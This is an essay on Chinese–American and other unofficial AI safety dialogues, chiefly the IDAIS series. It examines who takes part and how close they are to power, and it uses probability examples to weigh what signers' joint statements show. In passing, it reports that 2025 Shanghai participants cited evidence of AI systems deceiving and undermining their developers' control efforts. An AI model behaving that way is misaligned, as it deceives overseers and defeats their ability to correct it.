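# Who takes part in cross-border AI safety dialogues, and how close they are to power

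## The dialogues and the objection to their membership

Cross-border AI safety dialogues are meetings where scientists, policy experts and former officials from different countries discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) without speaking for their governments. The best known bring together people from China and the United States, whose companies build most of the leading systems and whose governments distrust each other. Some dialogues end with a published joint statement that participants sign as individuals, while others produce no public text.

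Since 2023 the signers have included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Sceptics argue that the organisers gather people who were already worried about AI and who have little say in any ministry, army or AI company. They conclude that agreement among these people shows little about what Beijing or Washington would accept.

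### Three tracks

Diplomats classify talks by the standing of the participants. Track I talks are official talks between governments, such as the summit at Bletchley Park in England. There, on 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration on the risks and opportunities of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day (UK government, 2023).

Some serving officials take part in Track 1.5 talks, but in a personal capacity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) fits this description, since it grew out of a scientists' meeting in May 2026 and staff of government agencies contributed to it "in their individual capacities".

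Participants in Track II talks do not represent their governments, though they may have close ties to them. For example, the Washington think tank Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, according to Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. Governments sometimes use such meetings as back channels or as a low-stakes way to test an idea, according to *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, an NPR report published by KPBS.

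Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues are hard to separate in practice. Most signers of the scientists' statements hold university posts, which suggests Track II, but an assistant chief executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator signed one of them in 2024. The label is therefore a poor guide to any one participant's distance from power, meaning the number of steps between that person and someone who can decide the matter under discussion.

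### Two families of unofficial dialogue

The dialogues fall into two groups. In the first, scientists discuss extreme risk. The main series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Its participants are mostly computer scientists and governance scholars, and its sessions end in a public statement. In the second group, security experts discuss military AI and the wider US–China rivalry. Participants include Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, along with think-tank specialists and former diplomats.

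The two families differ in publicity as much as in subject. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, joined several Track II discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She told KPBS that people there speak more candidly and feel no need to reach "any consensus that would become public". The complaint about misleading consensus statements therefore applies mostly to the scientists, since meetings like those Sacks joined don't issue consensus statements. The complaint about access to power applies to both families, though the answer may well differ between them.

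### The IDAIS meetings, 2023 to 2026

Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first session. Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who became founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua. FAR, an AI safety research group now called FAR.AI, organised the session with the Ditchley Foundation and Russell's research centre, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*. The conveners wanted to inform talks between governments and prevent the worst outcomes, including human extinction.

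They met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, but sources give different dates. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives 18–20 October 2023. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, gives 31 October, which is also the date of the statement in Emerging Technology Observatory's *IDAIS-Oxford Statement (2023)* (2023). The group most likely met in mid-October and released its statement on the eve of the Bletchley summit. The signers asked for mandatory registration of advanced models, outside audits and procedures for shutting down unsafe systems immediately.

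The second session took place in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024 and produced a list of "red lines", which are capabilities or behaviours that the signers said no AI system should ever have. On the second day the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The organisers report that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but do not name any of them.

The next dialogue took place in Venice on 5–8 September 2024, at a building of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank that co-hosted the event. The signers described AI safety as a "global public good" and proposed that states cooperate on it even while they compete elsewhere. They wanted agreements for AI emergencies, fuller safety guarantees from developers, and funding for research into how states could check each other's claims. Policy experts, including former heads of state, joined for the latter part of the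 programme.

The Shanghai meeting on 22–25 July 2025 was about deception by AI systems. The participants pointed to evidence that some systems already undermine their developers' attempts to control them, and they asked for red lines that an international body could verify. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were partners in the meeting. Afterwards the scientists again met senior Chinese officials and technology executives. The organisers mention no comparable visit to officials in Washington. That matters for any claim about access, because a dialogue can be close to one government without being close to the other.

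The fifth session met at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted it. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the four original conveners as signers, but not the other researchers who signed.

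This time the signers concentrated on terrorists, criminals and lone individuals. They expected such actors, even those with few resources, to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and they expected biological misuse to follow. They asked for, among other things, testing of the most capable models before release, under a legal agreement, and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders. They treated loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system, as a later danger and said the cyber problem should serve as a warning of it.

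That is a marked change of emphasis from Beijing and Shanghai, and it brings the scientists closer to the security family. Members of the Brookings–Tsinghua delegations have also written about whether the two countries could coordinate against misuse by non-state actors. A government can worry about attacks on its hospitals or power grid without believing in runaway AI. An IDAIS statement on this subject may therefore be closer to state positions than the earlier ones were, though many of the signatories are the same.

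The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit co-founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, runs the series. It began as a fiscally sponsored project of FAR.AI, which handled its money and legal obligations, and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The Forum says it takes no money from corporate AI labs. The organisers' accounts of the meetings name hosts and partners but not other donors. Refusing company money protects the dialogues from a charge of industry influence, but it also removes one possible tie to the firms whose conduct the signers want to change.

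### Three claims inside one objection

The objection to the membership of these dialogues bundles together three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

- Claim A: the participants already shared the dialogue's central concern about AI risk before anyone invited them.
- Claim B: the participants lack access to security establishments, armed forces and frontier companies, the firms that build the most capable models.
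- Claim C: their consensus therefore makes agreement between governments look greater than it is.

Claim A has some apparent support. The Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* gives the organisation's purpose as global coordination to minimise extreme AI risks, and an invitation on those terms appeals most to people who think the risks are real. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the Ditchley, Beijing and Venice statements. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that he also signed a call to pause giant AI experiments and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. Both date from the spring of 2023, months before Ditchley. His record alone cannot establish the claim for a list of thirty. Guests' sympathy is also not always accidental. In the same month as the first session, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) offered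 organisers best practices, including some on the choice of guests.

Claim B covers several institutions, and a participant can be close to one and far from another. A copy of the organisers' website, International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, lists the signatories of the first four statements. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, both Chinese AI developers, signed in Beijing. A co-founder of StepFun, another Chinese developer, and a researcher at the American company Anthropic signed in Shanghai. The unqualified claim is therefore wrong about companies, although one employee's signature is much weaker than a commitment by the firm. The claim looks stronger for the military, because no signatory on those four lists gives a post in an army or an intelligence service, though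 a few names are listed without any post.

Claims A and B can hold independently of each other. MIRI, a Californian research institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, lists Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao in the leadership of China's AI safety institute, which dates from June 2025. All three have voiced fears about superhuman AI. They are sympathetic participants, as claim A says, but their posts put them closer to the Chinese state than claim B suggests, though an AI safety institute is not a security service. The reverse case would be a group of economists who think warnings of extinction are overblown and who know nobody in any ministry. If they came round to a joint statement after three days of argument, that would be more interesting than agreement among people who were already convinced, though it would still not commit any government to anything.

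The two claims also call for different remedies. An organiser who accepts claim A should invite doubters, while one who accepts claim B should invite people with authority. A doubting professor would make opinion in the room more balanced but wouldn't bring the group closer to power. An official who has feared AI for years would add access without adding a dissenting view.

Claim C does not follow from A and B, even if both are true. A joint statement reports what its signers think. It can overstate agreement between governments only if readers take it as a sign of state positions, meaning what governments officially say or do. A reader who treats it as expert advice, to weigh on its merits, draws no conclusion about Beijing and so cannot be misled about it. Some readers do infer state positions from such statements, or come close. MIRI lists warnings by individual scientists alongside the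 founding of China's safety institute as promising signals "from China". This grouping is defensible when the scientist also holds a post in a state-backed body, but less so otherwise.

The objection also depends on there being a gap between the signers and their governments that the statement hides. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports a similar gap. Consultations before a 2026 international session on AI governance drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The American speaker at the session focused on adoption, growth and liberty. The figures show that a priority which dominates outside government can rank lower within it, but they do not show that IDAIS signers misjudge their governments, because the contributors were not the people who attend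 IDAIS.

People who raise the objection publicly tend to make only part of it. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist who takes part in Track II talks at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, comes close to claim B. He told KPBS that such talks need some government support on both sides to work, and that they "don't fill that vacuum" when leadership is missing. Other participants in the same report say the Trump administration is less engaged than its predecessors. Their complaint is that governments have stopped listening, which inviting different participants would not fix.

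Ya-Qin Zhang rejects the charge of irrelevance. After the Venice session he said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as references in making policy, a remark the organisers printed in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). He is a founder of the series and named no policy, so his word alone is not enough to establish this. Shanahan and Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, are more distant from IDAIS and give two specific cases in which Track II talks fed into official ones. Both cases concern military matters and come from the security family. If they are accurate, they count against claim B for retired generals and former diplomats but don't settle it for the computer scientists.

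## What a joint statement proves when its signers were selected

A selection effect arises when the way people enter a group is related to what an observer wants to measure in it. If Claim A is true, and the participants already shared the dialogue's central worry, then the safety dialogues have a selection effect. How much it weakens a joint statement as evidence depends on how strong the selection is and what a reader hopes to learn from the statement.

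### How invitations change the mix in the room

Imagine a field of 1,000 experts, 400 of whom are worried about catastrophic risk from AI. The numbers are invented. An organiser invites 9% of the worried experts and 1% of the others, which makes 36 worried guests and 6 others. The worried then fill 36 of 42 seats, or about 86%, although they make up only 40% of the field. As a formula:

(0.4 × 9) / (0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 1) = 3.6 / 4.2 ≈ 0.86

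Two smaller tendencies can combine to produce a ratio of nine to one, so the ratio doesn't prove that the organiser was biased. If organisers are three times as likely to invite a worried expert, and worried experts are three times as likely to accept, then worried experts are nine times as likely to attend. Guests who disagree with the statement can then decline to sign it, so the published list looks unanimous whatever happened in the room.

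An outsider can't tell from the share of worried people in the room what share of the field is worried, without knowing how much likelier organisers were to invite a worried person than an unworried one. Suppose 86% of the room is worried. If organisers invited everyone at the same rate, 86% of the field is worried too. If they were nine times as likely to invite a worried person, the share is 40%, and if they were 54 times as likely, it is 10%.

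Many readers don't correct for how the signers were selected. Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* reports experiments on how people form beliefs when a source has filtered their information. A substantial fraction of participants averaged only the information they saw and used the result as their estimate for the whole population. A list of signers makes the same mistake easy because it doesn't show who declined.

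### How much a statement should change a reader's mind

To judge how strongly a joint statement supports a claim about governments, a reader needs Bayes' rule as well as knowledge of who took part. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false.

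Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that Beijing and Washington agree on some limit to AI. Scientists from both countries then publish a joint statement calling for that limit. They wanted it all along, so the chance of a statement was 95% if the governments agree and 90% if they don't. The revised estimate is

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.19 / 0.91 ≈ 0.21

The reader has learned almost nothing. In another dialogue, where participants stay close to their governments' views, the chances are 60% and 10%. The same calculation gives 0.12 / 0.20, so the estimate rises from 20% to 60%. The table also shows what a reader should conclude if the talks end without a statement. All its inputs are invented.

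| Dialogue | Chance of a statement if governments agree | Chance if they don't | Estimate after a statement | Estimate after no statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who would sign anyway | 95% | 90% | 21% | 11% |
| Participants who follow their governments | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |

The dialogue whose members all want a limit produces a joint statement 91% of the time, against 20% for the other dialogue. This makes it the worse test of the two, because a statement from it is only weak evidence. A failure to agree would be much more informative, since something serious must be in the way if people who all want a limit can't agree on one. In that case, the estimate falls by almost half.

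A reader interested in state positions needs to know whether a participant would sign regardless of what the government thinks. Prior worry about AI makes that more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The members of a group could all fear AI and still refuse to sign anything their governments opposed. That group wouldn't belong in the first row, because its signatures would be good evidence of those governments' positions. Professors who ignore their governments would belong there even if they weren't worried about AI.

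*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that selecting evidence can help or harm a decision maker, depending on the statistical distribution of the data. The article compares the highest results from a larger pool with the same number of random results. The working-paper version opens with a medical example in which the healthiest patients take a new treatment, so good outcomes become more likely but each one is weaker evidence that the treatment works. Pointing out that a joint statement's signers were selected therefore doesn't refute it by itself. A critic also has to explain how they were selected and which inference that undermines.

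### Four uses of a joint statement

People cite joint statements as evidence of at least four different things, and selection harms them unequally.

Some joint statements cite scientific findings, such as the evidence of deception by AI systems that the IDAIS signers cited in Shanghai. Selecting the signers does little to weaken this evidence, because readers can look up the experiments and the results don't depend on who cites them. A sympathetic group may still overlook studies that point the other way. Selection does more harm to forecasts. Readers of the London forecast about cyberattacks had no result to check and had to rely on the signers' judgement.

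Formal scientific assessments reduce this problem by giving doubters a role, whereas people who object to a joint statement are missing from its list of signers. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes how Bengio's team wrote the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which the British government commissioned at the Bletchley summit. An advisory panel with representatives from thirty nations, the European Union and the United Nations could comment on drafts and record dissent. Ireland's representative dissented, noting a concern that the report's general tone was "excessively negative".

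Joint statements are also used to show the **spread of expert opinion**, and this is where selection does the most harm. In the invented example, 86% of the people in the room were worried, compared with 40% of the field. Inviting more people by the same method doesn't narrow that gap. A survey that samples from a known list of experts measures the spread better, and such surveys exist.

The number of signatures is also misleading, because thirty scientists who read the same papers and edited the same draft haven't reached thirty independent conclusions. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found experimentally that many people double-count sources that share information, and so let repeated stories sway them too much. The temptation to double-count is greater when the same people sign several statements.

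Readers also take statements as signs of a **state position**, and claim C is an objection to that use. How much selection weakens this evidence depends on the comparison in the table. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, according to Pouget and colleagues, so every sentence is direct evidence of what governments will accept. The process typically takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the panel of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. Line-by-line approval can therefore make a text less reliable about the climate while making it better evidence of what governments think. Partly for this reason, Pouget and colleagues recommend two separate AI reports, one involving governments deeply and one led by independent scientists.

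Finally, a joint statement may help show whether a proposal, such as mandatory registration of advanced models, is feasible. If specialists from rival countries can agree on terms that they all understand and think workable, then language barriers and technical disagreements can be overcome. Sympathetic participants are enough to test this, but their agreement can't show that a defence ministry would accept the terms, and it may hide objections that a hostile engineer would have raised early on. Their failure to agree would be a strong warning, for the reason given above.

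Organisers have sometimes hoped for several of these effects at once. Guest and colleagues suggested that a public summary could spread the knowledge that experts in both China and the United States are concerned, and hoped this would help prevent each side from neglecting safety because it expects the other to do so. Showing that experts in both countries are concerned requires only some sincere and competent experts in each, so selecting the signers hardly weakens that evidence. Preventing mutual neglect requires more, because a government deciding whether to restrain its own companies needs to know what the other government will do.

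### Does a Chinese signature reveal state permission?

Signatures may offer some evidence of state positions, which is a good counterargument to sceptics of the dialogues. Where a government supervises its academics closely, a professor may be unable to sign a foreign statement without official consent. The signature would then show official tolerance, and a Chinese signature could reveal more about Beijing than an American one does about Washington.

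Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer government connections on average than American ones, and judged that the Chinese government probably exerts stronger political influence over universities and companies. They cite the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a quasi-governmental developer of advanced models that receives money from both the central government and the city. They also note that at the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings of scientists on nuclear arms control, the Soviet participants were closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs.

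Suppose Chinese scientists need Beijing's permission to sign a statement. As an invented example, say there is a 20% chance that Beijing supports the proposal, a 50% chance that it is indifferent and a 30% chance that it is opposed. Say also that it lets scientists sign 90% of the time if it is supportive or indifferent, and 10% of the time if it is opposed. If they sign, the chance that Beijing is opposed drops from 30% to about 5%. The chance that it is supportive rises only from 20% to 27%, while indifference remains most likely, at 68%. Even on these generous assumptions, permission is good evidence that Beijing doesn't object but poor evidence that it agrees.

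The assumptions are open to doubt. Officials can have political influence over a university without requiring its professors to clear every signature. A scientist might need approval to travel but not to sign, or might sign first and answer for it later. Experienced academics may also judge for themselves what is safe to say. Their signatures then reflect their guesses about what officials will tolerate, which are more informative when they know the officials well. If nobody checks the signatures and the signers don't fear consequences, the signatures are no evidence of officials' views.

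Official silence is also ambiguous. Officials have probably noticed a prominent dialogue even if they say nothing about it. Guest and colleagues thought it neither possible nor desirable to hide participants' identities from governments, and senior Chinese officials met the IDAIS scientists around two of the sessions. Officials who know about a statement may stay silent because they consider it harmless, or because they want to see how foreigners react before taking a view. A meeting is stronger evidence than silence because it takes up an official's time, but governments also meet people whose advice they don't intend to follow.

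The weakest premise is that an opposed government would rarely allow a professor to sign. A professor's signature does not commit the state to anything, and even an opposed government may gain from it by looking responsible or by encouraging a rival to slow down. If the chance that such a government allows the signatures is 80% in the example instead of 10%, they lower the probability of opposition only from 30% to 28%. Beijing can easily permit a general warning about catastrophe, but a call for foreign inspectors in Chinese laboratories, or criticism of an existing Chinese policy, would be awkward to permit without some sympathy for it. Signatures on statements like these deserve more weight.

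State supervision also makes a statement weaker evidence of scientific opinion, because the more closely a signature follows official wishes, the less it shows about what the scientist privately believes. Guest and colleagues warned that government ties may limit what Chinese participants can say. A reader can't treat the same signature as both a strong sign of Beijing's tolerance and a fully independent scientific judgement.

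The argument applies only to Beijing. Washington doesn't vet the signatures of American professors in this way, so their signatures are weak evidence of its position. Even if a statement proved that Beijing supported a limit, the chance that both governments support it could be no higher than the chance that Washington does.

### When a sympathetic source is still worth hearing

Political scientists and economists have studied the closely related problem of a decision maker whose advisers have known leanings. Calvert's *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) showed that a rational decision maker can do well to consult a biased adviser, even one no cheaper than a neutral adviser, mainly because advice against a known bias is highly informative. Myers's *When biased advice is a good thing* (1998) applied the idea to foreign policy and three historical decisions. It argued that an unexpected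 recommendation from a biased adviser can alert leaders to a danger in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

A model from *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) makes it easy to calculate the effect of selecting signers. Suppose the net benefit of a new testing rule, in invented units, is equally likely to be any value from −10 to +10. An adviser knows the true value and recommends the rule whenever the benefit plus the adviser's own leaning is above zero.

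- An enthusiast with a leaning of +8 says yes to anything better than −8. The average benefit after that yes is only +1.
- A sceptic with a leaning of −4 says yes only above +4, so the average benefit after that yes is +7.
- If the enthusiast says no, the benefit must lie below −8, and its average is −9.

A government learns a little when a worried scientist calls for stricter rules, because even people who favour regulation reject the worst ideas. It would learn more if the scientist said something surprising, such as that a particular danger was exaggerated or that a favoured inspection method wouldn't work. For the same reason, a demand for limits on an industry carries extra weight when the industry's own employees sign it, provided that the limits would hurt their employer.

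Letterie and Swank also distinguish between consulting an adviser to learn and consulting one to persuade others. A policymaker who wants to learn should consult an adviser with similar leanings. Persuading a sceptical parliament may require an adviser closer to the sceptics, who will give the policymaker less useful information. So a government already anxious about AI can learn a lot from IDAIS scientists even if those scientists don't persuade a government that isn't anxious.

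Adding more scientists who lean the same way may not make a joint statement more convincing. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) studied two experts who advise a decision maker publicly, one after the other. The decision maker gains nothing from the second expert if both lean the same way, but benefits from consulting both if they lean in opposite directions, unless both are extremists. The model assumes that the experts know exactly the same facts, which is too strong for a real dialogue, where a worried biologist can add facts about DNA synthesis that a worried computer scientist lacks. But when signers share the same evidence on a question, a doubter's signature is stronger evidence for the statement than that of a tenth believer.

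Sceptical governments may even be rational to discount scientists who worry about AI risk. Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, consider sources that report the truth when they know it and their favourite answer when they don't. A decision maker usually does better with a source that leans the same way, unless the opposing source is sufficiently more reliable. If an official doubts AI risk, a fellow doubter who raises the alarm must know something, while a worried scientist who does so might only be giving their favourite answer. Worried scientists can overcome this disadvantage if their technical expertise makes them clearly better informed.

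These models are about whether a policy is wise. Dialogue participants also tell officials at home what the other side is prepared to do. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, examined when anyone should believe such a message. In his model, a mediator privately learns something about whether an opponent is willing to fight, and advises the other side on how much to concede. A mediator who cares only about peace will always say that the opponent is willing to fight, because a larger concession makes war less likely. Since this is predictable, nobody believes her, even when she is right.

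Kydd's illustrative figures show how strong the temptation to lie is. One side holds 60% of a disputed good and would have a 40% chance of winning a war, and the mediator's private information is right 60% of the time. When that information suggests that the opponent won't fight, an honest report carries a 20% risk of war, and a lie cuts that to about 3%. With these figures, the mediator tells the truth only if she is partly on the listener's side, caring about the listener's share of the good roughly 0.8 to 1.4 times as much as the listener does.

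Kydd contrasts two real mediators. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, warned Argentina through an envoy that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was correct, but Haig's sympathies lay with Britain, and the Argentine leader dismissed it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while Russian officials were warning Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd attributes this to Russia's known alignment with Serbia, although he cites a rival account in which Russia and Serbia had already drifted apart and the invasion threat didn't matter.

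The nearest parallel to a safety dialogue is a mediator who tries to convince two parties that each can trust the other. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, found that in a single encounter a mediator interested only in promoting cooperation will be ineffective. To succeed, according to the working-paper version, the mediator must prefer that neither side cooperates over one side exploiting the other. A scientist who would welcome a slowdown by either country, even a one-sided one, fails that test, so officials in Washington have a reason to discount the scientist's assurance that Beijing will reciprocate. The same assurance is more believable from a retired American general who would hate to see the United States restrain itself alone.

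Repeated contact eases the problem somewhat. In the same working paper, Kydd concluded that biased mediators in a continuing relationship can build trust if the bias isn't too great, which favours a series of meetings over a single event. But a series doesn't remove a practical difficulty he raised in 2003. The people who know the other side best have often come to share its views, and those their own government trusts most may have little to report. Haig's long association with British officials helped him judge that they would fight, but it also gave the Argentines a reason to ignore him.

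## How organisers choose participants

Organisers who want both trusted insiders and free thinkers have to trade one against the other. The fullest published advice for AI dialogues is the October 2023 guide by Guest and colleagues. Fynn Heide, who co-wrote it, also helped develop the first IDAIS session, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. He is now executive director of the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, according to the *Safe AI Forum* page of MATS, a research training programme.

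The guide came out on 31 October 2023, probably after the Ditchley guests met, so it is unlikely that anyone used the published text to choose them. It is evidence of how one organiser thought about invitations, but not of who was invited or who came.

Guest and colleagues had little direct evidence, so they looked for past meetings that brought people from different countries together to reduce the dangers of a powerful technology. They chose three: the Pugwash Conferences of Cold War scientists, the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, and a series of workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019. Their search was not systematic, and Asilomar is a loose match because, by their count, only 12 of its 139 participants came from institutions in countries not allied with the United States.

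They also drew on two handbooks, *Conducting Track II Peacemaking* by Burgess and Burgess (2010) and *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* by Jones (2015), and on their own experience of AI governance. They noted that the handbooks deal mainly with violent conflict and that they had "limited experience with safety dialogues in particular". Their conclusions are informed judgement, since they did not compare the results of dialogues with different kinds of participants.

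### The case for constructive guests

Guest and colleagues wrote mainly for meetings about catastrophic risk from misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend. Most participants would have a technical background, and none would officially represent a government. Guest and colleagues kept the scope narrow so that a meeting could make progress, and they also welcomed other kinds of dialogue.

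For such a meeting they recommend people who will "engage constructively", meaning people who want to solve the problem, understand how hard it is, respect the rules of the meeting and are ready to look beyond official positions. They hoped such people would examine questions together instead of negotiating.

Track II organisers have long kept officials out for a similar reason. John Burton, a former Australian diplomat who ran early workshops of this kind in the 1960s, thought inviting officials was useless because they would defend fixed positions, according to CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty*. He wanted people close to power who did not make decisions themselves.

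When governments choose their own delegations, the two sides can arrive with different agendas. At the first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). An unofficial organiser who picks both sides can avoid that mismatch, but none of the participants can commit a government.

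One reason for preferring technical people, Guest and colleagues argue, is that technical questions more often have right answers, so people from rival countries can work on them together and carry that habit into harder subjects. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) adds that scientists are more comfortable than political leaders with uncertainty and scrutiny. The article also warns that some scientists bring political bias to their work and calls for a wider range of disciplines and countries.

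Funding can reinforce the preference for scientists. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants for IDAIS, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, and gives the purpose of the second as bringing together "leading scientists from around the world". An organiser would find it hard to justify spending that grant on a meeting of military officers.

### Wanting to solve a disputed problem

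Most of these criteria come from peacemaking, but the requirement that guests want to solve the problem works differently for AI. Both sides in a war know they are at war, so even a commander who expects to win may want to explore ways to end it. But experts disagree about whether advanced AI threatens a catastrophe at all, so the requirement tends to leave out people who don't think it does.

This supports claim A, that participants already shared the dialogue's central concern, at least as a description of whom organisers would choose if they followed the advice. Guest and colleagues do not tell organisers to exclude people who doubt that concern, and someone who thinks extinction far-fetched may still be keen to make AI systems more reliable. But nothing in their list of desirable traits would lead an organiser to seek out doubters.

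Burgess and Burgess also recommend screening participants for their interest in peace and willingness to follow the rules, because people with neither can wreck a meeting. Yet they insist on including every group in the conflict, even militants, since an organiser can't change extremists' attitudes by talking only with moderates. They add that the people most likely to oppose peace sometimes want to work for it. Their example is the Parents Circle–Families Forum, which unites hundreds of Israeli and Palestinian families who have lost relatives in the conflict.

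Guest and colleagues adopted part of this advice. They suggest inviting a mix of hawks and doves on the other countries, so that the group keeps its influence with both camps. However, a group of Americans and Chinese could meet this standard even if every member feared superhuman AI. Its joint statement might be better received in Washington, but it would not better reflect the range of expert opinion about AI.

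Inviting the unconvinced also carries a practical risk, because warnings about AI may make them more eager to build it quickly. Guest and colleagues report that they and people they knew had repeatedly seen this happen, so they ask facilitators to keep the discussion on safety. An organiser who shares the worry may hesitate to invite powerful people who aren't yet concerned, although changing their minds would matter most.

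### Advice that favours access

The same list of traits includes good connections to the groups the dialogue should influence. Guest and colleagues expected much of a dialogue's effect to come from participants talking privately to their own organisations, more than from any public text. On that theory, a participant whose organisation doesn't listen to them contributes little, however constructive they are in the meeting. Burgess and Burgess also look for people with links to those who can make changes, and they favour mid-level leaders of large organisations, who can spread an idea further than ordinary members.

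Organisers face a trade-off between access to officials and independence, which practitioners call the "Autonomy Dilemma". An article in Canadian Government Executive explains that organisers often invite retired senior officials because serving officials will listen to them. But there are few retired senior officials, and they may think too much alike. A more independent group has freer discussions, but its ideas are less likely to reach policy because officials don't know or trust its members. The article offers no easy solution.

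Guest and colleagues advise organisers to make sure participants understand the limits of one another's power, because trust suffers when a company or university acts against what its own employee said in the dialogue. Readers of a joint statement are not told about these limits. Organisers could state what each signer can and cannot decide, which would make the misreading behind claim C less likely.

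The authors also favour inviting guests from third countries, who might make a meeting feel less like a contest between the United States and China. But of the ten countries that had produced the most AI research, they found that only India was neither one of those two nor a clear American ally. Adding experts from the leading research countries could therefore tilt the meeting against China, while guests from neutral countries might know less about the subject.

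### What the security dialogues look for

Descriptions of the security dialogues emphasise government experience more. DefenseScoop (2024) described one series, which met in Thailand in May 2024, as bringing together influential experts "with close government ties". Its preview drew on participants, who may have wanted to seem well connected. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists former officials alongside experts from academia, think tanks and industry as participants in an October 2025 dialogue on the digital economy, which covered AI and semiconductors.

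None of these descriptions lists fear of an AI catastrophe as a requirement for participants. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the survival of the think tank's dialogue with Tsinghua to mutual interest rather than trust, because both governments recognise that AI could cause unintended escalation. Claim A is therefore weaker for these groups, although their members are more likely to bring official positions with them.

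Governments play a larger part in other formats. According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), Chinese government agencies and local authorities sent representatives to a Beijing meeting in August 2026, and the American participants included the Asia Society. Governments also nominate the members of the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page shows that Brazil chose a university professor and Canada chose its chief science adviser. Nomination gives a professor a standing that an organiser's invitation can't, but it also means nobody can screen the panel for constructive people.

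Organisers can divide topics and participants among several dialogues. Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar (2023), in *Track 2 Dialogues*, offer a general model for matching the form of a dialogue to its circumstances and participants. For AI, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* assigns national security matters to governments and new approaches to safety to Track II, and suggests that industry groups either admit Chinese companies or set up separate talks with them. Under this division of labour, a meeting of scientists does not need to include generals, as long as the generals have their own talks.

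### Officers and company researchers

Guest and colleagues suggest spending little time on military uses of AI, such as cyberattacks or submarine detection. They fear that discussing these uses would lead participants to think in zero-sum terms, as governments tend to do about national security. Although this advice is about topics rather than guests, it gives military officers little reason to attend.

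It is also hard to reconcile with an example they take from Jones, who thought a working group of Indian and Pakistani submariners might break a deadlock because its members shared an experience. A commentary in China-US Focus argues that the most productive talks on AI and military security will probably continue to be unofficial ones focused on practice rather than principles.

Inviting company researchers raises a different concern, that they might reveal how to build more capable systems. Guest and colleagues consider this risk small, since researchers can already share insights at conferences. They still suggest that organisers consider leaving out people who work directly on the most advanced capabilities, unless their presence would be particularly valuable. Doing so would deprive the dialogue of the people who know best what the next models can do.

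Guest and Williams (2024) note in *Topics for track IIs* that developers may be wary of letting employees attend. They list subjects that are unlikely to expose secrets, including red lines and lessons from putting safety practices into effect. Choosing such subjects lets organisers include company staff.

### Returning guests

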